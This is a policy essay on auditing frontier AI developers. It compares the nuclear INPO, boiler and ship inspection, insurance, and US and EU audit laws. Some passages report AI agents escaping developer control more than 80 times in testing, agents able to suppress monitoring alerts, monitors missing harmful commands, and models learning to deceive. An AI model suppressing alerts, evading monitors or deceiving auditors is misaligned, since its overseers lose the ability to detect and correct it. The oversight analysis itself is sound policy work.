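In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 study of how the industry changed, reports that the utilities running nuclear plants had little to do with one another before the accident. Officials remembered each one as an "island unto itself". The utilities learned from the accident that a failure at the worst-run plant in the country could turn the public and the government against them all. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards as well as obey stricter government ones, and two months later the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees attributes their unity to "a mutual internal threat", meaning the utilities that ran their plants unsafely.

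INPO isn't independent by the standards people now propose for AI assessors. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) shows a board of twelve chief executives and two presidents from member utilities, and a budget of $81.6 million that came mainly from members' dues. The AI researchers' open letter of September 2026 would rule out such a body because the companies it examines govern it. But no single utility can choose its inspectors, negotiate their fee or take its business to a rival. INPO depends on the industry as a whole, which wants bad plants to be found.

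The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described its inspections in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). At the time, INPO visited each of 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more reviewing their findings. Engineers who run the same kind of equipment at their own plants are hard to mislead, and they can use what they learn when they return.

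INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president privately tells the utilities' chief executives every plant's grade, and an executive whose plant received a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO names only the plants that earned a 1, an honour one former executive compared to an Academy Award. The other executives may also lend staff to a struggling plant, since an accident there would hurt them too.

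Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer for the industry, covers plant damage and losses from interruptions, and it charges less for plants with the best INPO ratings. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and the oil spill commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending the utility's cover. No utility had tried to leave. INPO can also suspend an unresponsive member after taking the dispute to its chief executive and board, but by 2007 it had never needed to.

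INPO keeps each plant's results private, but it encourages utilities to show them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and makes sure the NRC hears of any defect that the law requires a utility to report. A plant manager who ignores INPO therefore risks trouble with a regulator that can shut the plant. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, says INPO's checks are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

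INPO didn't start with this much authority. According to a presentation on the website of CSIS, an American think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it emerged stronger after a review by senior executives. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had resolved a safety problem.

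### The fall of Philadelphia Electric's management

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania. A year later they gave it a 5, on a scale where lower grades are better. In October 1986 they saw some improvement and changed the grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. The company then investigated and heard allegations that nearly all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Witnesses described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

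The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. But in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's board dated 11 January 1988, INPO itself gave more of the credit to six General Electric engineers the company had hired to make its operators more professional. When managers didn't act on what the engineers told them, the engineers went to the NRC. By then the plant had run for about 15 months since first receiving a rating of 5, so the commission's statement that a 5 triggers a shutdown can't have applied in those years.

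INPO had much more influence on what happened next. At the chief executive's request it formed a panel of five industry advisers, but the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without a proper panel review. The company blamed the operators, while INPO blamed headquarters. In August a committee of the company's board asked INPO's president, Zack Pate, for a briefing, and he told it that the company's basic approach to running its nuclear plants had not changed. In September his inspectors gave the plant another 5. In December the company refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation. Pate telephoned to insist that a safety organisation had an "inherent right" to the facts, and the company gave in. No law gave him that right, and he based his claim on membership of the industry.

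In his January letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have faced any consequences. INPO also asked the chief executive to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The request showed that INPO's confidentiality protects a member only while that member cooperates.

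Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, and the chairman retired in April. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the campaign group TMI-Alert, attributes both departures to INPO's criticism.

The company faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as pressure from INPO. The closed plant was costing it $5 million a month in replacement electricity, and in February the state's utility commission ordered it to cut its rates by $37 million a year until the plant restarted. The NRC wrote that the company produced a comprehensive plan only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". INPO told the board which managers were responsible, but the board had more reason to listen while the plant was shut. Similar warnings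 had achieved much less in the previous two years, when the plant was running.

### The case against secret grades

People who lived near Peach Bottom in 1986 had no way of knowing that INPO had given the plant its lowest grade. In September 1988, after months of asking, Pennsylvania's governor ordered the plant's operator and INPO to release their files, and the operator appealed. Campaigners also sued the NRC for INPO reports it held, but lost in 1992. ELR's summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), reports that a federal appeals court allowed the government to withhold commercial information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish.

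The reports draw on candid comments from plant staff, and chief executives probably tolerate harsh grades more easily in private. But secrecy stops outsiders from checking whether INPO is strict enough. Around 2010 about 40% of plants had the top grade, which could reflect excellent plants or lenient inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

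The industry's results improved. According to INPO, the typical plant produced 63% of its possible output in the early 1980s and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Nobody can say how much INPO contributed to this, because the NRC's rules also changed and operators gained experience.

Following INPO's advice often paid for itself. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An AI developer has less to gain financially from safety advice. Some safety work makes a model more reliable, but a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests may also block paying customers.

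### Boilers and ships

German factory owners had used insurance to support inspection a century before INPO. In 1865 a steam boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person. As Koivula and Tlaie recount, more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect boilers and insure them, which grew into the first of the TÜV testing organisations. Insuring the boilers gave the association a good reason to inspect them strictly, because it could lose money if an inspector passed a cracked one. German states later began to accept such associations' inspections in place of their own officials', which gave owners another reason to join.

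Ship inspection also began with insurers, but the inspectors, called classification societies, compete with one another. Each society checks a ship's hull and machinery against its own rules and issues a certificate. The practice developed in eighteenth-century London, where insurers at Edward Lloyd's coffee house wanted to know which ships were sound. Today an owner without a certificate from a reputable society will struggle to get insurance, and many governments also rely on the societies for official inspections.

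But the shipowner chooses the classification society and pays it. In 1799 shipowners who resented the insurers' ratings started their own register, and the two registers competed until they merged in 1834. In 1998 the tanker *Erika* moved from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA. In December 1999 it broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil, and French courts later convicted RINA over the disaster. The leading societies have agreed rules to stop owners from escaping overdue repairs by switching societies, and port inspectors publish figures on how often they detain each society's ships.

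Insurers can therefore force owners to get a certificate without ensuring that it is reliable. If a dozen bodies can issue it, an owner whose ship is in poor condition will look for the most lenient one. INPO avoids this problem because American utilities have no rival body to join, but for the same reason nobody else is likely to expose a grade that is too generous.

### Insurance for AI

By 2026 some insurers were selling cover for specific AI failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information, while others were trying to avoid the risk. Since January, standard wordings for American business liability policies have included optional exclusions for generative AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly.

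Insurance exclusions for AI could help assessors. If a firm's ordinary policy covers AI without mentioning it, nobody asks for an audit. Once the policy excludes AI, the firm has to buy separate cover, and the insurer can demand an audit before selling it. This works only if insurers are willing to sell that cover.

Koivula and Tlaie attribute insurers' reluctance to the systemic and global nature of the risks. If 1,000 businesses each buy $1 million of cover, and each has a 1% chance of claiming in a given year, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will receive more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the only danger is a fault in it that hits them all at once, the insurer will on average pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected payout is still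 $10 million a year, but a small insurer would go bankrupt when the fault occurred, and even a large one would charge extra for the risk.

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it has agreed to pay. If a developer buys $200 million of cover and its model causes $10 billion of harm, the insurer bears none of the other $9.8 billion. The largest developers can also pay most claims themselves, so losing cover matters less to them than to a utility that must be insured to run its reactor. For now, insurance probably gives assessors more authority over the businesses that use frontier models than over the companies that train them.

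### What customers could demand

Software companies already submit to outside checks because customers insist on them. Large buyers routinely ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, the kind of security certification that METR obtained. A bank or health service could similarly refuse to buy a frontier model without an audit of the developer's safety practices.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write such audits into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses like health and defence. They also want government contracts to require insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. There is little sign that large buyers have adopted either proposal for frontier developers.

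A buyer has less power to demand an audit when only three or four companies sell what it needs. If all of them refuse, it must accept their terms or use a weaker model. Governments have more power than other buyers because they buy so much and because a contract with them reassures other customers, but an official who wants the best model this month may not insist on an audit.

Buyers also need a certificate worth asking for. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, lets an auditor certify how an organisation manages AI. Certification can show that a company has someone responsible for risk and a process for reviewing it, but it reveals little about whether a particular model would sabotage its developer's research. The AI Underwriting Company, which employs two of Brundage's co-authors, offers a standard for AI agents together with audits and insurance. This combination resembles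 the German boiler association's and gives the company a stake in the quality of its audits. But the scheme mainly suits businesses that sell AI agents, many of which run on another company's model. If several schemes compete, buyers will have to learn which are strict, as ship insurers did.

### Peer pressure among rivals

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place for AI developers to put pressure on each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance, supports research and helps members share information about threats. It does not seem to inspect or grade its members, so an executive at one company has little basis for telling another that its safeguards are the worst of any member's.

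The chemical industry's experience suggests that outside inspections matter. Its Responsible Care programme began in 1985 after a leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association can expel companies that don't comply, though the oil spill commission cites an analysis that credits informal pressure from other executives more than formal penalties. But when Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared American chemical companies in 2000, they found that members, who at the time faced no outside inspections like INPO's, were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

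AI executives respond to one another. Sam Altman promised employee-like access on the same day as Dario Amodei, but nobody made him explain to his peers why OpenAI's agreements provided less than that. METR's spring 2026 study of four developers, which ended in a private report for each, came closest to what INPO does. With their consent, METR could bring the four chief executives together and show them how their companies compared.

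### Would one developer's accident hurt the others?

Nuclear utilities had a financial reason to fear each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every other operator has to contribute. Jack Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with INPO's creation. He probably overstates its importance, because in 1979 the law capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor. The fear that the public would turn against nuclear power altogether was surely stronger. AI developers have no such shared liability, so lawsuits against one company cost its rivals nothing directly.

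AI developers also compete more fiercely than the utilities of 1979, most of which sold electricity in separate territories. If one developer's AI agents break into a hospital's systems, that developer's customers may move to another. It is hard to imagine a Google engineer inspecting OpenAI's training systems the way utility engineers inspect each other's plants for INPO. The oil spill commission saw a milder version of this problem in oil companies' trade secrets, and also noted the companies' fear that cooperating on safety would lead to antitrust claims. Still, American utilities kept sharing safety information through INPO after deregulation made some of them rivals.

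In other ways AI developers have more to fear from each other than nuclear utilities do. A reactor accident mostly harms one region, while a model that escaped its developer's control could spread to computers anywhere, including those of the developer's competitors. Developers also share weak points, such as the faulty tests at Irregular that affected four of them in 2026. They had not created a common inspection body by late November. But the utilities took nine months to create INPO after an accident that frightened the whole country, so it is too early to conclude that AI developers won't do something similar.

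Even in nuclear power the shared fear may be fading. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place said that newcomers understandably want to protect their designs, and that INPO was preparing non-disclosure agreements with some of them. Insurers use INPO's practices as a reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor, so they may eventually push these companies to join. Nieh justifies the NRC's plan to inspect plants less often by the strength of the industry's own safety culture, but that argument won't apply to newcomers that stay out of INPO.

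## Does a legal duty to be audited produce real cooperation?

A law can force a developer to admit an auditor, which insurers, customers and rivals have so far failed to do in frontier AI. Getting the developer to cooperate is much harder. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier developers, but they don't start until 2028, so for now the best evidence on how audit laws work comes from other kinds of software. New York City has required employers to publish audits of some hiring software since 2023, yet researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits.

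### What an audit law has to settle

Suppose a legislature passes a one-sentence law: "AI developers must have an independent audit every year." Halden, the invented developer from earlier, could comply by paying its chief executive's former business partner to spend an afternoon reading the company's website and send her a letter. It could also decide that it is a software company rather than an AI developer and ignore the law.

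To close these loopholes, a law would have to define which companies it covers, ideally without leaving that decision to the companies. It would have to specify who may audit and what standard they must apply, and give the auditor a right to see records and question staff. It would also have to require that the report go to someone outside Halden and that a bad report have consequences.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | White House Accord |
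|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with "systemic risk"; outside evaluation is a commitment of those that sign the Code | Auditors; no developer has to hire one | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, but with no audit duty | The six companies that signed |
| Who may audit | Qualified independent evaluators, or experts the Commission appoints | Auditors on a state register, some with a special state designation | An independent third party with expertise in frontier safety | No rule | An external auditor or evaluator |
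| Standard | The Act's duties and the Code's commitments | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | Mainly the developer's own safety framework | No audit standard | None that a court could apply |
| Right of access | "Appropriate" access under the Code; the Commission can demand more | None | All materials reasonably necessary | None for an auditor | No legal right |
| Who sees the report | The Commission; the public may get a summary | The audited company | The state and the public, with redactions | The state and the public see the developer's own reports | No legal duty to publish |
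| After a bad report | Orders to fix or withdraw a model, and fines of up to 3% of turnover | Nothing automatic for the developer | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Similar penalties for breaking the Act, but no audit to reveal a breach | No legal penalty |

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, but it is voluntary. OpenAI could therefore present its narrow agreements with four assessors as fulfilling the Accord, and no official could rule that they didn't.

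### Europe gives the power to a regulator

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and reduce the dangers, but it doesn't itself require testing by outsiders. It presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice, which a company can sign to show that it complies with the Act, adds outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

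The Code has two large exceptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant company a reason not to search very hard. The Code also doesn't define "appropriate" access for the evaluators a company does appoint, which is why researchers proposed the three access levels described earlier.

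Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, and if they aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model, including its source code if the Commission asks. The Commission can order a developer to fix a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer for refusing access, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

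The Commission has far more authority than any other arrangement in the table provides, but an evaluator whom a developer invites under the Code can't compel anything. Such an evaluator is more like INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, whose private advice carried more weight because a regulator could close the plant. The Commission's powers are too new to judge by results.

### Illinois will audit developers against their own promises

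Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or within 90 days of first qualifying, whichever is later.

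The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier safety. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. A regulator or court will probably have to decide whether a large commercial partnership, like Accenture's with Anthropic, counts as a financial interest.

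Illinois law gives auditors a broad right of access. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes it as covering all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published with cuts. But the developer can impose security and confidentiality rules, and "materials" may not clearly cover some of what assessors have needed most. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, relied on conversations with OpenAI's researchers and on free computing power, and an Illinois auditor might have to argue for access to both.

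The law's weakest point is the standard that auditors apply. They check whether a developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, but each developer writes its own framework. Suppose Halden promises in its framework that a person will review every alert from its monitoring system within four hours. An auditor can sample 200 alerts, find that 30 waited longer and report a breach. If Halden promises only "timely review where appropriate", the same 30 alerts may not count as a breach. Halden's lawyers will notice this before the first audit, so the law may encourage developers to make vaguer promises than they do now.

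The developer also decides what to remove from the report before it sends it to the state and publishes it, on grounds such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. The published version must describe and justify the cuts as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Lawyers disagree about how much the state can see. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to read the full report, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says developers must provide a copy of the report on request. The developer must keep the full text for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so an investigator with a subpoena might still obtain it.

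A bad audit report doesn't stop a release. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Illinois's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, up to a maximum of $3 million. A developer at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns that in a little over two days, and the largest developers earn it much faster. The publicity would probably hurt them more.

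### California regulated the auditors first

California has twice come close to requiring audits of frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that included them. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in 2025, but only after its supporters dropped audits that would have started in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among the changes made to address opposition. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on reports that developers write themselves.

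SB 813, one of California's two laws of September 2026, has the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. The organisations must report to the state each year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at any company.

AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI. A test of a model's hacking skills probably wouldn't count, but a review of whether Anthropic follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires might. METR may therefore have to register to do that kind of review.

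The register's rules address several of the conflicts of interest described earlier. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't judge systems they helped to build, or assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the company in the previous 12 months. A draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

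The report goes to the client, with no general duty to publish it, but it must list any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This rule is useful and adds little burden. For example, if a company refused to let the auditor interview staff, it couldn't show the report to customers without revealing the refusal.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought the state's work forward. California must now publish criteria for verification organisations by May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, and finish key work on the register by December 2027. Newsom also asked in the order whether frontier developers should be required to have verifiers on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

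*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report dated 16 November that Newsom presented two days later, recommends that the state set baseline standards and that licensed verifiers turn them into tests. Developers would have to undergo this testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Verifiers would get sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Neither account mentions a duty to embed verifiers inside the company, so the state may have settled for continuous testing instead.

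The panel also wants the state to consider assigning verifiers to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Having the state assign auditors would relieve most of that pressure. A less helpful proposal is to fund a public computing programme with a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors. The surcharge would give developers another reason to buy the smallest audit the law allows.

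The most drastic proposal would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime. An assessor who found such evidence could finally take it to somebody able to act the same day. None of this is law yet, and California's legislators, who return on 7 December, have removed an audit requirement before.

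### A federal bill could replace the state laws

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored it, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is an original cosponsor, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has championed this model, praises the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix gaps early, before a catastrophe is imminent.

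The bill grew out of a 269-page draft published in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft called for audits twice a year, double the frequency Illinois chose. It would also have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. If Congress passed both measures before 2028, federal audits could replace the Illinois ones before the first took place. But if it passed the block and then delayed the audits, developers would avoid both federal and state audits.

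*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. That timetable was optimistic, since none of the 11 related bills that cleared committee in the summer had reached the House floor.

### Eighteen audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is a cautionary example for anyone drafting an audit law. It requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

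This audit has a simple measure, unlike anything in frontier AI. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city set no pass mark, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool.

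For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents as a job applicant might. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example because its score outweighs every other factor. An employer whose recruiters glance at each application can conclude that a person makes the choice and the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, uses it and ignores the law, or uses it but has concluded with its lawyers that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

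Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had the strongest reason to decide that the law didn't cover them. Because employers could make that decision themselves, the mandatory audit was in effect voluntary, and readers couldn't tell why an employer had published no audit.

Enforcement didn't make up for this. New York State's comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about such tools to the city's hotline never reached that department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

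Frontier AI laws should avoid the worst of this, because there are only a few large developers and a revenue threshold is hard to dispute. OpenAI can't plausibly claim that it doesn't train frontier models. But developers will probably still have discretion over smaller decisions, such as whether a safety framework covers a model that only staff use, or whether a document is "reasonably necessary" to an audit.

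### What Europe's platform audits add

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced a more substantial set of audits. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover, among other things, how these services handle illegal content and assess the risks they pose to society. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. The audit report must explain anything the auditor couldn't examine.

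The law also requires platforms to reply to audits, a duty that AI assessors can't rely on. If an audit isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify refusing. The Commission gets the full text, and the public gets a redacted version.

Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. The auditors, mostly large accounting and consulting firms, gave several platforms, including X, negative conclusions on some of their duties. The law had got auditors into X, which seems very unlikely to have volunteered for this, and had obliged it to publish the critical findings of an audit it had paid for.

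The audits were weaker on the questions that matter most. An auditor can check whether a platform has a working complaints form, but the law also requires "reasonable" and "effective" measures against risks to elections or mental health, and there is no established test for either word. Auditors often had to use the platform's own interpretation and benchmarks. Some also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They understandably didn't want to contradict the regulator's later findings, but as a result readers learned least about the most serious suspected breaches.

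### Auditing without an agreed standard

An auditor needs standards for how to audit, such as how to choose a sample and what records to keep, and standards for what counts as safe enough. Laws tend to supply the first kind, which is easier. Accountants have refined such rules for decades, so Illinois can sensibly require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Almost no standards exist for what counts as safe enough in frontier AI.

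In the earlier example, Halden's monitor missed a harmful command in 41 of 50 tries. A good auditor can establish that this count is correct and that the tries were realistic. But if Halden fixes the monitor and it then misses 2 in 50, no standard determines whether that is acceptable. According to Fathom, the FRONTIER Act would require "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Two competent verifiers could disagree about whether 2 in 50 is adequate, and Halden would hire the one who thought it was.

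AB 1405 acknowledges the gap by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Legislators could also wait for better standards, but Cotra argues, as discussed earlier, that nobody yet has a settled way to check claims about losing control of AI, and a committee can't write one by a deadline. Rushing to set an exact measure is also risky. Local Law 144 has one partly because selection rates are easy to count, and an employer can score well on it while its software rejects good candidates for absurd reasons. A frontier AI law that required an exact number in 2027 might produce only a score on a test that models have learned to pass.

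Until better standards exist, a law could rely less on auditors' judgement and require them to report more evidence. Auditors who can't certify that a model is safe can still report what the company claimed, what they checked, and what the company wouldn't show them. California's panel has a reasonable plan for the longer term, because regulators can revise baseline standards as verifiers learn which tests find real problems. But verifiers would have to share their methods, which they may not want to do while competing for clients.

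### The lawsuit as a lever

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without waiting for an audit law. He filed the suit on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

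California's suit against OpenAI relies on two old, general legal ideas. One is the state's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which Bonta says OpenAI broke by misleading people about its safety. The other is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

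A state can subpoena information that an invited assessor can only request. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. METR's investigators, by contrast, had agreed not to ask whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern.

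The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000 for the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit. That is a negligible sum for OpenAI, although courts can count violations in other ways that produce far larger totals. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. An order could include an outside monitor whom OpenAI couldn't dismiss, which would put the monitor in a stronger position than METR has at either company.

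Lawsuits can also make developers less open. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Pusateri cited the company's detailed and independent reports as proof of good faith. A developer's lawyers might conclude that such reports mainly help plaintiffs, and advise against commissioning more.

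California considered a way to make audits attractive to those lawyers. An early draft of SB 813 would have let a developer sued over an injury defend itself by showing that an approved body had certified its model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces both versions, but the final law includes neither. Under that law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

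The protection would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer. It would also have made lenient certifiers valuable, since their approval could save a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Dropping the protection was probably right, because nobody can yet tell which certificates deserve trust.

### Cooperation or paperwork?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing only for show.

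New York City's experience supports O'Shaughnessy, and so does Gujarat's, where a court required audits and the auditors made up readings. The best moments in voluntary AI assessment also involved behavior that is hard to require by law. When METR questioned Anthropic's account of how it had trained a model, Anthropic checked again and corrected the account. A company that dealt with its auditor through lawyers might have repeated its original answer.

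Voluntary assessment has reached only developers that agreed to it, and a developer with something to hide is the least likely to agree. Anthropic's openness to METR is therefore weak evidence about xAI. Europe's platform audits suggest that a law can get such companies audited, provided that it covers them clearly and a regulator reads the results. Local Law 144 met neither condition, so it is better evidence against badly designed mandates than against mandates in general. In Gujarat, audits became far more honest under the same legal duty once plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors.

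Illinois has fixed the first of New York City's mistakes but still lets developers choose their auditors. Its audits will probably show whether companies have the staff, procedures and records they claim to have, which is useful to know about a developer that has never let anyone check. The auditors are unlikely to discover that a model learned to deceive during training, because they are hired to check compliance with a framework and have little reason to look for deception.

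The larger danger is that legally required audits displace better voluntary ones. Once Illinois requires an audit, a developer under pressure to cut costs could buy a modest one, publish the summary and stop inviting assessors who ask harder questions. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting a deeper assessment count towards the legal duty, so that a company that is more open than required doesn't pay for two audits. SB 813 already directs California to accept work done for similar requirements where it can. If other states did the same, METR's access at Anthropic could help satisfy an audit law, as long as METR also checked the more routine matters the law covers.

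## How have armed forces treated independent safety bodies?

Lawmakers often exempt their country's armed forces from rules that apply to companies. Britain's Health and Safety Executive can inspect a barracks, but it can't prosecute the Ministry of Defence, so it issues a formal censure instead. American service members generally can't sue their government over service-related injuries. A defence ministry therefore faces less risk from regulators and courts than a company like OpenAI does.

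Armed forces also have better reasons than most companies to keep outsiders away. An assessor who examines a submarine's hull learns how deep it can dive, which could help an enemy. Only people with a security clearance can do such work, and the public may never read the result. Troops can die because of delays if they must keep using worse equipment while testers check its replacement. Rank also makes disagreement harder, since the officer who wants a ship at sea may outrank the one who thinks it unsafe.

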